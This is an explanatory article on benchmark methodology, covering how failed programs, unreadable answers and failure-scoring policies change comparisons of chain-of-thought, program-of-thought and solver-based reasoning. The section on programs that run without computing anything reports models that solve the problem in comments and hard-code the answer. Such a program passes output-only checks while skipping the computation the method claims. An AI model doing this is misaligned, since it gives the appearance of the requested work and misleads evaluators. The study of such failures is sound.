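# How failed programs, unreadable answers and refusals distort comparisons of language-model reasoning methods

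## From a model's response to a score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Results are usually reported as accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Because a model responds in text, the evaluator (whoever runs the comparison) needs software to find the intended answer in that text and check it against the reference answer. This step is mostly routine for one method on one benchmark. It matters more when the compared methods ask the model for different kinds of text, because the software must then process each method's responses differently and can fail at a different rate for each.

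### One word problem, three methods

Suppose two shelves hold 50 books between them, and the upper shelf holds 8 more than the lower one. How many books are on the lower shelf?

In chain-of-thought (CoT), the model writes its reasoning in prose and then states an answer:

> Without its 8 extra books, the upper shelf would match the lower one, and the two would hold 42 books. Half of 42 is 21. The answer is 21.

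The evaluator's software looks for the closing sentence and reads off "21". Nothing has to run.

In program-of-thought (PoT), the model writes a program, usually in Python, and the evaluator takes its output as the answer:

```python
total_books = 50
extra_on_upper = 8
ans = (total_books - extra_on_upper) / 2
```

This response doesn't contain the number 21, so the evaluator has to separate the code from any text around it, run it, and read the variable `ans`. Division in Python gives a decimal number, so the value is 21.0, and the evaluator also needs a rule that 21.0 and 21 are the same answer. Program-aided language models (PAL) are a close variant in which the model can mix lines of code with prose steps, written as comments that Python ignores.

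In a solver-based method, the model only translates the problem into formal logic or constraints, and a separate solver finds the answer:

```
lower + upper = 50
upper = lower + 8
solve for lower
```

*Solving Math Word Problems by Combining Language Models With Symbolic Solvers* (He-Yueya, Poesia and colleagues, 2023) used this approach with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The evaluator extracts the equations, passes them to the solver and picks out the requested variable. Logic puzzles need one more stage. In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), the model formulates the problem, a solver works on it, and an interpreter turns the solver's output (say, a list of positions) into one of the answer options.

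*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides problem-solving into parsing the question, planning the steps and executing them. With CoT, the model does all three. With PoT, it parses and plans, for example by deciding to subtract 8 before halving, and the interpreter executes. With a solver, the model only parses. As the model does less of the work, more software has to process its text before the answer can be scored.

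### What the first papers claimed

PoT and PAL appeared within weeks of each other in late 2022. Both addressed a common error, in which models set up a calculation correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) notes that a model with a 90% chance of getting each addition right has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right. It reports an average gain over CoT of around 12 points. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the gain was about 8 points on mathematical word problems and 15 on financial questions. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, OpenAI's code model Codex scored 63.1% with CoT and 71.6% with PoT.

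In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) got 72.0% on GSM8K with Codex, against 65.6% for CoT with the same model, so the method alone added 6.4 points. Their headline lead of 15 points compares PAL on Codex with CoT on Google's much larger PaLM-540B, which scored 56.9%. The gap was far wider when they replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, with PAL scoring 61.2% and CoT 23.1%. In 16 of the 25 pairs of CoT responses they inspected, the reasoning was nearly identical for the small and large numbers, which suggests that arithmetic was the main cause of CoT's lower score.

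The CoT baseline varies between these papers. Codex with CoT on GSM8K scored 63.1% for Chen and colleagues, 65.6% for Gao and colleagues, 62.5% for He-Yueya and colleagues, and 62.7% for Ye and colleagues. The spread of about three points is nearly half of PAL's gain over CoT with the same model. We cannot tell from the figures alone how much of the spread comes from prompts and how much from scoring.

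Later work has mostly confirmed that the advantage comes from executing the code. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested six models, none of them a frontier system, on 40 algorithmic tasks. Prose reasoning scored 17.21%, and having the model write code and then simulate it scored 17.37%. When Python ran the same code, the score was 48.84%. The simulation succeeded where execution failed in only 1.61% of cases. The approach has also expanded beyond single programs. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes its development from PoT to systems that reuse procedures across tasks. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) reports that ordinary models with repeated access to an interpreter can match or beat specially trained reasoning models on eight tasks.

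So the gain comes from execution, which is also the step that prose answers skip and where programs can fail.

### The steps, and what goes wrong at each

The evaluator's software finds the answer or code in the model's response, runs any code, normalises the result, compares it with the reference, and averages the marks.

*PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about systems that change state, instructs models to write a line with "Final Answer:" followed by a true/false value or an integer. A parser looks for that line. If the marker is missing, the parser takes the last standalone value of the right type. If there is no such value, the question counts as incorrect and stays in the total.

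Other reasonable extraction rules can give different results. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) applied five rules to the responses of five reasoning models and found that different rules could extract different final answers from the same response, and that the choice of rule significantly affected scores. Some responses contain no final answer. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) limited models from the Qwen family to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per response on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, and 49 of the 450 responses hit the limit before reaching a final answer.

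With PoT, the parser has to find a program, and the program has to contain the reasoning as executable code. Chen and colleagues noticed that models given no worked examples sometimes wrote their reasoning as comments, which Python does not execute. They discouraged this by lowering the probability of the "#" character that starts a comment.

Then the code has to run, but it may contain a syntax error, crash or never finish. *A Closer Look at Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) separates parse errors from execution errors for logical formulas. A solver can also run without errors but return no usable answer because the formulas contradict each other or allow several solutions.

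A program that runs can still return the wrong kind of value. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the program calculates that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, but the multiple-choice options are clock times. They send the output back to the model and ask for the closest option. This is sensible, but it adds a second model response, which may also be wrong.

The clearest cases of correct answers being marked wrong occur when responses are compared with the reference answer. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, at first classed 168 of 3,042 model-question pairs as reasoning failures. A manual check found that models had often given the right answer in different words, or had written "2-6" with a slightly longer dash than the answer key. After the benchmark's developers added explicit answer options to nine questions and reran every model on them, the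 count fell to 77.

The comparison step can change which model looks better. When Yang and Hou graded answers to the same MATH problems with mechanical matching rules, DeepSeek's models trailed Qwen by 7.89 points. After a panel of three language models rechecked selected answers that the rules had not accepted, DeepSeek's models led by 6.89 points. But the panel rechecked 70 DeepSeek answers and only 24 from Qwen, so the reversal reflects which answers were rechecked as well as how the panel graded them.

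Averaging looks like plain division, but the evaluator has to choose the divisor: all the questions, or only those that produced a usable answer.

The final accuracy figure does not distinguish these faults from wrong reasoning. Yang and Hou therefore record whether each response finished and contained a readable answer before anyone judges whether the answer is right. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses a second, more lenient parser for a similar purpose. In that study, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning scored very badly on GSM8K and the easier MATH levels, and the diagnosis was that it did not reliably produce final answers the strict parser could read. The strict score remained the official one.

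A program can also run without errors and still misstate the question. In one of Pan and colleagues' error cases, GPT-4 mixed up "above" and "below" and wrote a constraint with the order reversed. A solver can't detect this mistake if the constraint is well formed, so a successful run shows little more than that the syntax was valid.

All this makes the comparison uneven, because a prose answer needs only one readable line, while a program has to be findable, be valid Python, run to the end and return the right kind of value. A failure at any of these steps can lose an answer whose reasoning was sound. Models that write poor code are affected most. Gao and colleagues found that CoT beat PAL on an early OpenAI text model with weak coding ability, and *FinanceMath* (2023), a benchmark of financial calculations, attributes some models' poor PoT results to the fact that fewer than 60% of their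 programs ran. However, a crash is visible, so the evaluator can retry or switch methods, whereas a multiplication error in the middle of a paragraph is easy to miss.

### Putting the failures into the arithmetic

Four quantities separate these effects. The execution rate, *e*, is the share of all questions for which the generated program or formulation runs and returns a result. Executable accuracy, *a*, is accuracy on those questions only. Coverage is the share of questions for which the evaluator gets a usable answer from any source. End-to-end accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly after every retry or substitute the method allows.

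The score also depends on the failure policy, which is the evaluator's rule for questions whose programs failed. The evaluator may count them wrong, drop them, retry, guess, or use another method's answer. Let *f* be the accuracy that this policy credits on the failed questions.

Suppose there are N questions and R of the programs run. Of those R, C give the correct answer. Among the other N − R questions, the failure policy credits D as correct. Then e = R/N, a = C/R and f = D/(N − R), and

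end-to-end accuracy = (C + D)/N = (R/N)·(C/R) + ((N − R)/N)·(D/(N − R)) = **e·a + (1 − e)·f**

This follows from counting alone, so it holds whether or not failures are random. They probably aren't, because the questions whose programs crash may be harder than the rest. That is a reason not to read *a* as the score the method would get if every program ran.

An invented example shows how much *f* can change PoT's score even when the model's programs stay the same. On 200 four-option questions, CoT gets 144 right, or 72%. PoT produces 160 programs that run, and 136 of them are correct, so e = 0.80 and a = 0.85. If the 40 failures count as wrong, f = 0 and PoT scores 68%, behind CoT. If the evaluator guesses at random, f is 0.25 on average and PoT scores 73% on average. If CoT answers the failed questions and gets 18 of them right, f = 0.45 and the score is 77%. Dropping the failures gives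 85%, which is equivalent to setting f = a.

Published numbers fit the identity. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) gives the case f = 0, where overall accuracy is execution rate times execution accuracy. On GSM8K, Ye and colleagues report that Python programs answered 98.4% of questions and were right on 73.8% of those, while their solver answered 93.0% and was right on 77.2%. Multiplying these rates gives an overall accuracy of about 72.7% for the programs and 71.8% for the solver, so the solver is less accurate overall even though it is more accurate on the questions it answers.

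Pan and colleagues use CoT as a fallback, so their *f* is CoT's accuracy on the questions whose formulations would not run. On a set of law-school admission puzzles, 32.6% of GPT-4's formulations ran and 60.0% of those gave the right answer, which contributes 19.6 points to the reported total of 43.04%. The other 23.5 points must have come from CoT, which makes *f* about 35%, almost exactly CoT's score on the full set. CoT therefore supplied more than half of the solver method's correct answers on these puzzles.

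Execution rate and coverage can also differ. On a benchmark of family-relationship puzzles, only 3.5% of Ye and colleagues' solver runs ended in an error, but another 20.5% gave no answer because the formulas were contradictory or ambiguous. The execution rate was therefore 96.5%, while coverage was 76.0%. Either can serve as *e*, provided *a* covers the same questions. A fallback that always answers would raise coverage to 100% without improving the solver.

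Prose also has an equivalent of *e*, although comparisons often leave it out. Beiser and colleagues assign their prose baselines an execution rate of 100% because prose does not have to follow a formal language. But a prose response must still contain a readable answer. In Yang and Hou's MATH runs, only 398 of the 450 Qwen responses (88.4%) contained a final answer that the parser could read. If the execution rate were set at 100%, the other 52 would count as wrong answers.

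## Running generated programs and recording why they fail

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) notes that papers on solver-based methods usually report the execution rate separately from the accuracy of the programs that ran. Whether a program runs can depend on how the evaluator extracts the code from the response, what the code may do, and how long it may run, so these rules affect both figures.

### Finding, running and logging the code

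The first step is to extract the program from the model's response. Models often surround the program with explanation and put it between code fences, which are lines of three backticks that make a chat window display the text as code. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) describes a typical clean-up. The software removes any reasoning before the answer and takes the text between the fences, even if the closing fence is missing. If the model wrote only the body of a function, the software restores the function's first line.

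The evaluator then runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits its access to files and the network. This protects the machine from code that nobody has read, but it also adds ways for programs to fail. Tong and colleagues let their programs use five scientific libraries, while other evaluators allow none. In *NS-Copilot* (2026), an agent system for neuroscience analysis, 25 of 325 runs failed, and in eight of these the program had tried to import a module that the sandbox did not permit.

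The sandbox also needs a time limit, or one endless loop will stop the whole evaluation. After the run, the evaluator collects the answer from an agreed place, which may be a variable such as `ans`, a function's return value, or the printed output. A program that calculates 21 but never prints it fails only if the evaluator reads the printed output.

Finally, the evaluator logs the raw response, the extracted code, any error message, whether the response hit its token limit, and the outcome. The main kinds of failure look like this for the bookshelf problem (50 books, with 8 more on the upper shelf):

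| Outcome | Example | What the evaluator finds |
|---|---|---|
| No code | "The lower shelf holds 21 books." | Nothing to run |
| Protocol violation | A correct program followed by a sentence, where the rules demand code only | A response that breaks the rules, whatever the code would do |
| Syntax error | `ans = (50 - 8 / 2` | A bracket that never closes |
| Missing import | `ans = math.floor((50 - 8) / 2)` | No definition of `math` |
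| Runtime error | `ans = (total - extra_on_upper) / 2` | No definition of `total`, because the program had named it `total_books` |
| Timeout | `lower = 0`, then `while 2 * lower + 8 != 50: lower += 2` | A loop that jumps from 20 to 22 and never ends |
| Cut-off output | `ans = (total_books - extra_on_` | A syntax error in a response that reached its token limit |
| No value or wrong type | `ans = "21 books"` | A clean run that returns text instead of a number |

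Python's error messages don't correspond exactly to these causes. A cut-off program usually causes a syntax error, and a forgotten import usually causes an undefined-name error. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), which tests models on disguised algorithmic problems, traces 46.5% of all crashes to syntax or indentation errors from truncated code or from prose that had leaked into the code block. An evaluator who recorded only "crash" would often mistake a length limit or formatting fault for a programming error.

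The programming language also affects which label a failure gets. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) points out that Java and Rust raise an error when input has an unexpected format, while the usual C and C++ input functions silently skip whitespace. The same mistake is therefore recorded as a runtime error in Java or Rust but as a wrong answer in C or C++.

Some failures have little to do with the model. *GIM* (2026) found a median empty-response rate of 1.1% across 53 test configurations, but rates of 8–13% for a handful with high reasoning budgets, where long reasoning ran into server errors, timeouts and length limits. Empty responses need their own category in the log, because a "no code" label would suggest that the model had ignored its instructions.

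### Code fences and the apparent decline of GPT-4

In 2023, a formatting change made GPT-4 appear much worse at programming. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. They sent each response, unedited, to the site's automatic judge and called it "directly executable" if the judge accepted it. GPT-4's rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

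The prompt had asked for code only, but the June version put code fences around its programs. A fence is not valid Python, so the judge rejected the response whatever the code inside it did. The paper also gives the scores after removing all non-code text:

| Model version | Accepted as written | Accepted after removing non-code text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
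| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

The code fences and other stray text account for the entire drop. With that text removed, the June version solved nine more of the 50 problems than the March version, although that is a small sample. Removing it also narrowed GPT-4's March lead over GPT-3.5 from 30 points to 6.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing in Chen, Zaharia and Zou's paper suggested a loss of capability. They also objected that the test had checked only whether the code formed a valid program, not whether it was correct. The judge also runs tests, so this does not quite match Chen, Zaharia and Zou's definition. But a fenced program never reaches those tests, so the objection holds for most of GPT-4's June responses.

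Chen, Zaharia and Zou still count the code fences as a problem, because the model ignored an instruction and could break software that depends on it. That concern is reasonable for someone building such software, but an evaluator comparing reasoning methods should strip the fences and report the violation separately.

The same paper also reports a change in the opposite direction, on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. GPT-4 with a standard agent program matched the reference answer on 1.2% of these questions in March and 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version found the right answer, but the agent program could not parse its response.

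### A study that separates three kinds of failure

Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) built this separation into their scoring in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*. They wrote each of 85 school algebra problems as a story, as an equation, and as a description of the equation in words. Five models answered them: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B.

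In the code condition, the model had to put Python between specified markers, write nothing else, and assign the result to a named variable. A missing marker or forbidden command counted as a protocol failure, a crash or timeout as an execution failure, and a wrong answer from a program that ran as a mathematical failure. The models failed at different stages, and some were accurate when their code ran but could not reliably produce code that ran. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures were protocol failures. Nath and colleagues suggest that its reasoning was often correct or nearly correct, but that it did not restrict its output to code, and they cite developers' reports of similar behaviour.

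Another possible explanation is the ban on imports. The sandbox supplied exact fractions and square roots, but a model that opened its program with `from fractions import Fraction`, a normal habit in Python, would break the rules even if the program was otherwise correct. Since stray prose and forbidden commands fall into the same category, we can't tell from the protocol count how many of Gemini's failures came from each.

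A larger problem is that the direct-answer condition was not CoT, because the models had to give a final answer with no explanation or intermediate steps. If a model did better with code, the gain could have come from executing the code or from having room to write out its steps. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether PoT beats CoT.

The study's significance tests also look doubtful. The accuracy difference between the two conditions was statistically significant for the story and equation versions, but the effects were small. The reported test statistics and effect sizes imply about 2,500 observations for each version, but 85 problems, five models and two conditions give only 850. If the rest are repeated runs of the same questions, they are not independent evidence. With 850 observations, the largest effect would have a p-value of about 0.03, above the study's significance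 threshold of 0.0167.

### How much of PoT's deficit comes from failed programs

*FinanceMath* tested 51 models from 16 organisations on 1,000 questions, using both CoT and PoT. It attributed poor PoT scores to failed programs only when fewer than 60% of a model's programs ran, and concluded that when more than 80% ran, the score mainly reflected the model's reasoning.

The paper shows execution rates only as points on a chart, but its accuracy figures allow a rough check. If failed programs count as wrong (*f* = 0), dividing PoT accuracy by CoT accuracy gives the execution rate at which the programs that ran would be as accurate as CoT. Failures can explain PoT's whole deficit only if the actual execution rate is at or below this break-even rate.

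| Model | CoT accuracy | PoT accuracy | Break-even execution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 67.0% | PoT ahead |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.8% | 60.3% | PoT ahead |
| Codestral 22B | 16.2% | 30.4% | PoT ahead |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 35.1% | 32.0% | 91% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 31.4% | 10.8% | 34% |
| Command R+ | 18.7% | 2.3% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 21.0% | 1.0% | 5% |

Mixtral 8x22B is the paper's example of a model held back by failed programs. Failures could explain its whole deficit of about 21 points only if no more than about a third of its programs ran. At an execution rate of 60%, failures would explain only about 13 points, and the rest would have to come from programs that ran but gave wrong answers. The 60% threshold is therefore too generous as a general rule.

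The 80% threshold has the opposite problem. Claude 3 Haiku trails by three points with PoT, and a failure rate of 9% would be enough to explain the gap. Even GPT-4o, which does better with PoT, could be losing up to 17 points to failures if only 80% of its programs ran. The thresholds describe a pattern across models, but to assess a single model, the evaluator needs its actual execution rate.

The lowest scores may reflect formatting faults rather than the models' programming, especially the 1.0% from a model that specialises in mathematics. The PoT prompt ended with an open code fence and the line `def solution():` for the model to continue. If a model wrote only the body of the function, the extracted code would fail unless the evaluator's software put that line back. This explanation is a guess, but reading a few dozen raw responses would settle it.

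Another setting, the limit of 512 output tokens for all models, could have hurt CoT instead. The human-written Python solutions have a median of six lines, so a typical program fits easily. A prose solution is longer and gives its answer in the last sentence, so the answer is lost first when the response is cut off. In Yang and Hou's tests, which used different models and questions, some responses hit a limit four times as high.

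The limit probably mattered little for at least one model, Llama 3 70B. The developers examined 50 of its failures and attributed 49 to misunderstood financial concepts (27), wrong arithmetic (19) or misread tables (3), so at most one was due to truncation. The 19 arithmetic errors also suggest that much of this model's 14-point gain from PoT was real. Wordier models may have lost more answers to the limit, but without a count of truncated responses we can't say how much of their PoT advantage came from it.

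### The language the model has to write

Solver-based methods add another choice, because each solver has its own input language. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, gave four models the same logic questions and had them write for three solvers: Z3, Prover9 and Pyke. Each prompt contained one worked example, and a formulation that failed got no retry and no random guess. Each cell below gives the execution rate, then the accuracy over all questions:

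| Model | Z3 | Prover9 | Pyke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.3% / 73.5% | 94.1% / 91.7% | 99.9% / 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.5% / 78.8% | 87.6% / 80.8% | 66.1% / 55.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 87.6% / 86.1% | 85.3% / 63.8% | 53.8% / 44.6% |
| Command R+ | 82.8% / 80.6% | 59.4% / 53.0% | 60.6% / 52.9% |

Of the four models, GPT-4o ranks last with Z3 and first with Prover9. With Z3, all four were right on at least 97% of the formulations that ran, so the Z3 ranking mostly reflects how well they wrote Z3's syntax. With Pyke, by contrast, nearly all of GPT-4o's formulations ran, but about one in seven gave a wrong answer. The Pyke figures also leave out the hardest of the three datasets, because Pyke has no built-in way to express "either A or B, but not both".

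Small errors can change these rates greatly. When Lam and colleagues reran an experiment from Ye and colleagues' *SatLM*, the execution rate fell from 99% to 20% because GPT-3.5 kept leaving a closing bracket off one command. Their rule was that an invalid formulation yields no answer, but they made an exception for this error because it had not been a problem in the earlier studies. This seems sensible, but it means that the Z3 results depend partly on which errors the evaluators excused.

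Solvers can also run out of memory. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) had GPT-4o write programs for the same logic-grid puzzles in Python and in Prolog, a logic programming language. On puzzles with five houses and three features, GPT-4o scored 70% with Python and 75% with Prolog. With a fourth feature, it scored 62.5% with Python but zero with Prolog, because Prolog ran out of stack space, the memory it uses to track unfinished steps. We therefore can't tell from the zero whether GPT-4o had described the puzzles correctly.

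Whether a model can write a solver's language depends heavily on its training. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models can be Logical Solvers*, found that on one logic dataset, 0.33% of the formulations written by the base version of CodeLlama-13B would run, compared with 71.33% for the version with extra training in following instructions.

Newer models still have trouble with unfamiliar languages. In *CangjieBench* (2026), a test of a little-known programming language, GPT-5 failed mostly because it used the syntax of other languages. *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on programming games, each with its own small instruction set. Between 41% and 89% of first attempts did not parse, depending on the game.

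In the worst of these games, the only instruction subtracts one number from another and then determines where the program goes next. GPT-5.5, as judge, gave the models' plans for this game an average of 1.71 out of 3 and their code 0.77. In a game about wiring logic gates, the two scores were nearly equal, at 2.60 and 2.54. These scores are only a rough guide because another model assigned them, but they suggest that in some languages a good part of the failure comes from turning the plan into code.

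### What fails in 2026

In more familiar languages, execution rates in 2026 studies are often around 90%. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from three open-weight reasoning models for *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, and 1,791 of the programs ran (89.6%). In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026), 88.0% of 7,936 calls to model-written code returned an answer. NS-Copilot's execution rate was 92.3%.

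Averages can hide large differences between models. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, each model had up to three chances to repair faulty Z3 code. After these repairs, none of Claude's programs were invalid, compared with 6.1% of GPT's, 15.6% of Qwen's and 23.6% of DeepSeek's. "Invalid" also covers code that ran but produced a contradiction, so these are not pure crash rates.

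The published breakdowns suggest that crashes are now a bigger problem than protocol violations, at least where the evaluator's software tolerates code fences and stray text. In Amonkar and colleagues' study, Qwen wrote most of the programs that produced no output, and these programs called Z3 functions that do not exist. Of the 955 failed calls in the study of cost-efficient models, 343 were to a function that the code did not contain, 332 ended in a runtime error and 247 ran past the 60-second limit. Syntax errors in Python have become fairly rare. *CodeEval* (2026) reports a rate of 1.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for runtime and logic errors.

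The two exceptions are strict rules, which can still make protocol violations the main failure, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and smaller models, which have trouble with formats. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to build a set of logical rules using software tools. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b gave malformed tool names on 17 of 24 samples, and Qwen's 9-billion-parameter model never produced a program that would parse on 12 of the 19 samples it completed.

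The four frontier models in that study had no failures of this kind. GPT-5 still got 27.6% of the questions wrong, mostly because its rules ran but did not cover the question, so the solver gave no answer. For models like these, a log that records only crashes would miss most failures.

### Programs that run without computing anything

A program can also run cleanly because it has nothing to do:

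```python
# Without the 8 extra books there are 42, and half of 42 is 21
ans = 21
```

The model has solved the problem in a comment and hard-coded the result. This program cannot crash, so it raises the execution rate, and the evaluator will mark it correct. But the model used CoT, so the answer lacks the protection against arithmetic errors that PoT is supposed to provide.

In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the programs Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote for algorithmic tasks had a hard-coded answer, while 6.3% had syntax errors and 11.5% returned the wrong type of value. In one example, the task was to count the large objects in certain positions in a picture. The program set two counters to zero, worked through the picture in comments, and then set the counters to 2 and 1. It returned 3, but the right answer was 1.

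Amonkar and colleagues found far less hard-coding than Stein and colleagues did. Only 47 of their 1,791 working programs (2.6%) were hard-coded, and 40 of those came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, on one set of scheduling problems in Python. Their prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, which may explain part of the difference. Stein and colleagues' tasks also included pictures, which give a program no data to work on unless the model first writes down what it sees.

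Hard-coding causes errors when the model's own reasoning is wrong. Amonkar and colleagues compared each program's output with the answer the model had already reached in its reasoning. All 26 hard-coded programs passed when that answer was right, but none of the other 19 passed when it was wrong. Of the 84 programs that did their own search after the model had reached a wrong answer, 32% found the right one. When the reasoning is right, scores based only on output can't distinguish the two kinds of program, so an evaluator has to look at the code.

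Stein and colleagues' system automatically checks each program for hard-coded answers, syntax errors and wrong types, and sends it back to the model with feedback if it finds any. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this cut the number of faulty programs on algorithmic tasks by 65.1% compared with PoT. Over all 30 of their benchmarks, accuracy rose by 8.6 points on an average that gives extra weight to the hardest tasks. That gain also reflects other parts of the system, such as switching to CoT for questions that don't suit a program.

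Amonkar and colleagues showed the model placeholders instead of the problem's values, and gave the program the real values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the passages in which the models solved the problem themselves, with no loss of accuracy. For problems whose numbers are easy to separate from the text, an evaluator can use the same idea to test for hard-coded answers, by running the program again with a total of 60 books instead of 50. A program that does the calculation will return 26, while one with a hard-coded answer will still return 21.

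## Deciding how a failed program is scored

Once the log shows which programs failed, the evaluator has to decide what those questions contribute to the score. This is the term *f* in the identity given earlier, where end-to-end accuracy equals e·a + (1 − e)·f. The main choices are:

| Failure policy | Credit for a failed program | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Count it wrong | None | How often the method finds the answer without help |
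| Drop it | None, and the question leaves the total | How often the answer is right when the program runs |
| Retry with the error message | Whatever the repaired program earns | How often the model succeeds if it can debug its code |
| Guess at random | One divided by the number of options | How the method would do if it had to answer every multiple-choice question |
| Fall back to CoT | Whatever CoT earns on that question | How well the two methods work as one system |
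| Have the model simulate its code | Whatever the model's own working-through earns | How much the model can do without an interpreter |

Each of these is reasonable for some purpose, but they can put the same set of programs well above CoT or well below it.

### The same programs under four policies

Pan and colleagues published enough figures to score their solver-based method, Logic-LM, under four of these policies. On AR-LSAT, the law-school admission puzzles from the first section, GPT-4 had an execution rate of 32.6% and an executable accuracy of 60.0%. This means that 75 of its 230 formulations ran, and 45 of those gave the right answer. The policy determines how to score the 155 formulations that failed to run.

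If the failures count as wrong, Logic-LM scores 45/230, or 19.6%. Each question has five options, so guessing at random on the failures would add 31 right answers on average and bring the score to 33.0%. Pan and colleagues used CoT's answers for the failures instead, which gave the 43.0% they reported. If the failures are dropped, the score is 45/75, or 60.0%.

The table repeats the calculation for GPT-3.5 on the same puzzles and for GPT-4 on FOLIO, a set of 204 expert-written logic questions with three options (true, false or uncertain). On FOLIO, 79.9% of the formulations ran and 80.4% of those were right.

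| Failure policy | AR-LSAT, GPT-4 | AR-LSAT, GPT-3.5 | FOLIO, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count failures wrong | 19.6% | 6.5% | 64.2% |
| Guess at random (average) | 33.0% | 24.3% | 70.9% |
| Fall back to CoT (as reported) | 43.0% | 25.5% | 78.9% |
| Drop failures | 60.0% | 57.7% | 80.4% |
| *CoT alone, for comparison* | 35.1% | 22.5% | 70.6% |

On AR-LSAT with GPT-4, CoT beats Logic-LM by 15 points if failed programs count as wrong and by 2 points if the evaluator guesses their answers. CoT loses by 8 points if Logic-LM has a fallback for failed programs, and by 25 points if the evaluator excludes them from the total. On FOLIO, CoT wins by 6 points if failures count as wrong, ties if the evaluator guesses, and loses by 8 points with the fallback and by 10 points with failures excluded.

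With random guesses for failed programs, Logic-LM scores so close to CoT that luck could decide which comes out ahead. If the evaluator's software picks a random option for each failed AR-LSAT question, the score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and Logic-LM will beat CoT in a little under one run in five. On FOLIO, it will win roughly half of runs. Giving each failure a fifth of a mark on AR-LSAT, or a third on FOLIO, produces the same average score without the random variation.

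A more serious problem with dropping failures is that a method could score very well even if its programs ran on only a handful of easy questions. The GPT-3.5 column illustrates this problem. GPT-3.5 produced only 26 formulations that ran, and 15 of them were right. GPT-4 solved three times as many puzzles, yet the two models' scores are only about two points apart when failures are dropped.

A fairer comparison drops the same questions for CoT. Pan and colleagues didn't publish CoT's score on the questions whose formulations ran, but we can work it out if the fallback reused the CoT baseline's answers, which is likely because they set the models' sampling to be as repeatable as possible. GPT-4 with CoT got about 81 AR-LSAT questions right, including 54 of the 155 whose formulations failed. That leaves 27 right out of the 75 whose formulations ran, or about 36%. The solver got 45 of those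 75 right, or 60%. The same calculation for FOLIO gives CoT about 70%, compared with the solver's 80%.

These figures also suggest that the questions whose programs failed were no harder for CoT than the others. On AR-LSAT, CoT scored about 35% on those questions and 36% on the rest. On FOLIO, it scored 73% on them and 70% on the rest, although there were only 41 such questions.

The calculation gives a simple rule for a CoT fallback. Both methods have the same answers on the failed questions, so those cancel out. If *c* is CoT's accuracy on the questions whose programs ran, then

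score with fallback − score of CoT alone = **e·(a − c)**

For AR-LSAT, the difference is 0.326 × (0.60 − 0.36), or about 8 points. Even with a fallback, the combined method will score below CoT if the programs that run are less accurate than CoT on the same questions.

This happened on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial deduction problems. Every GPT-4 formulation ran, and Logic-LM scored 83.2% against 98.8% for CoT. The paper's statement that Logic-LM significantly outperforms CoT on all datasets is wrong for GPT-4. On a set of ordering puzzles, every formulation ran again, and Logic-LM scored higher, with 87.6% against 75.3%. These two results are the easiest in the paper to interpret because neither depends on how failures are scored.

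### MAmmoTH's hybrid decoding

In *MAmmoTH*, Yue, Qu and colleagues (2023) had their models try PoT first on mathematics questions, then answer again with CoT if the program did not run. They call this hybrid decoding. They trained open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on a mixture of CoT and PoT solutions, so that one model could produce either. The model writes prose by default, and writes a program when a sentence requesting one is added to the question.

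The paper claims that hybrid decoding improves performance on every test set. Its detailed results cover six models and nine test sets, and in 50 of the 54 comparisons the hybrid did beat PoT alone. Two were ties. In the other two, both with the 7-billion-parameter MAmmoTH, the score fell:

| Test set | PoT alone | Hybrid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq (simultaneous equations) | 48.2% | 41.2% | −7.0 |
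| MMLU-Math (multiple choice) | 44.6% | 42.6% | −2.0 |

If the hybrid replaces only failed programs, these falls should be impossible. PoT alone scores zero on a program that doesn't run, so using CoT's answer instead can't lower the score. The answers from programs that did run stay the same. SimulEq has 514 questions, so a fall of seven points means about 36 fewer right answers.

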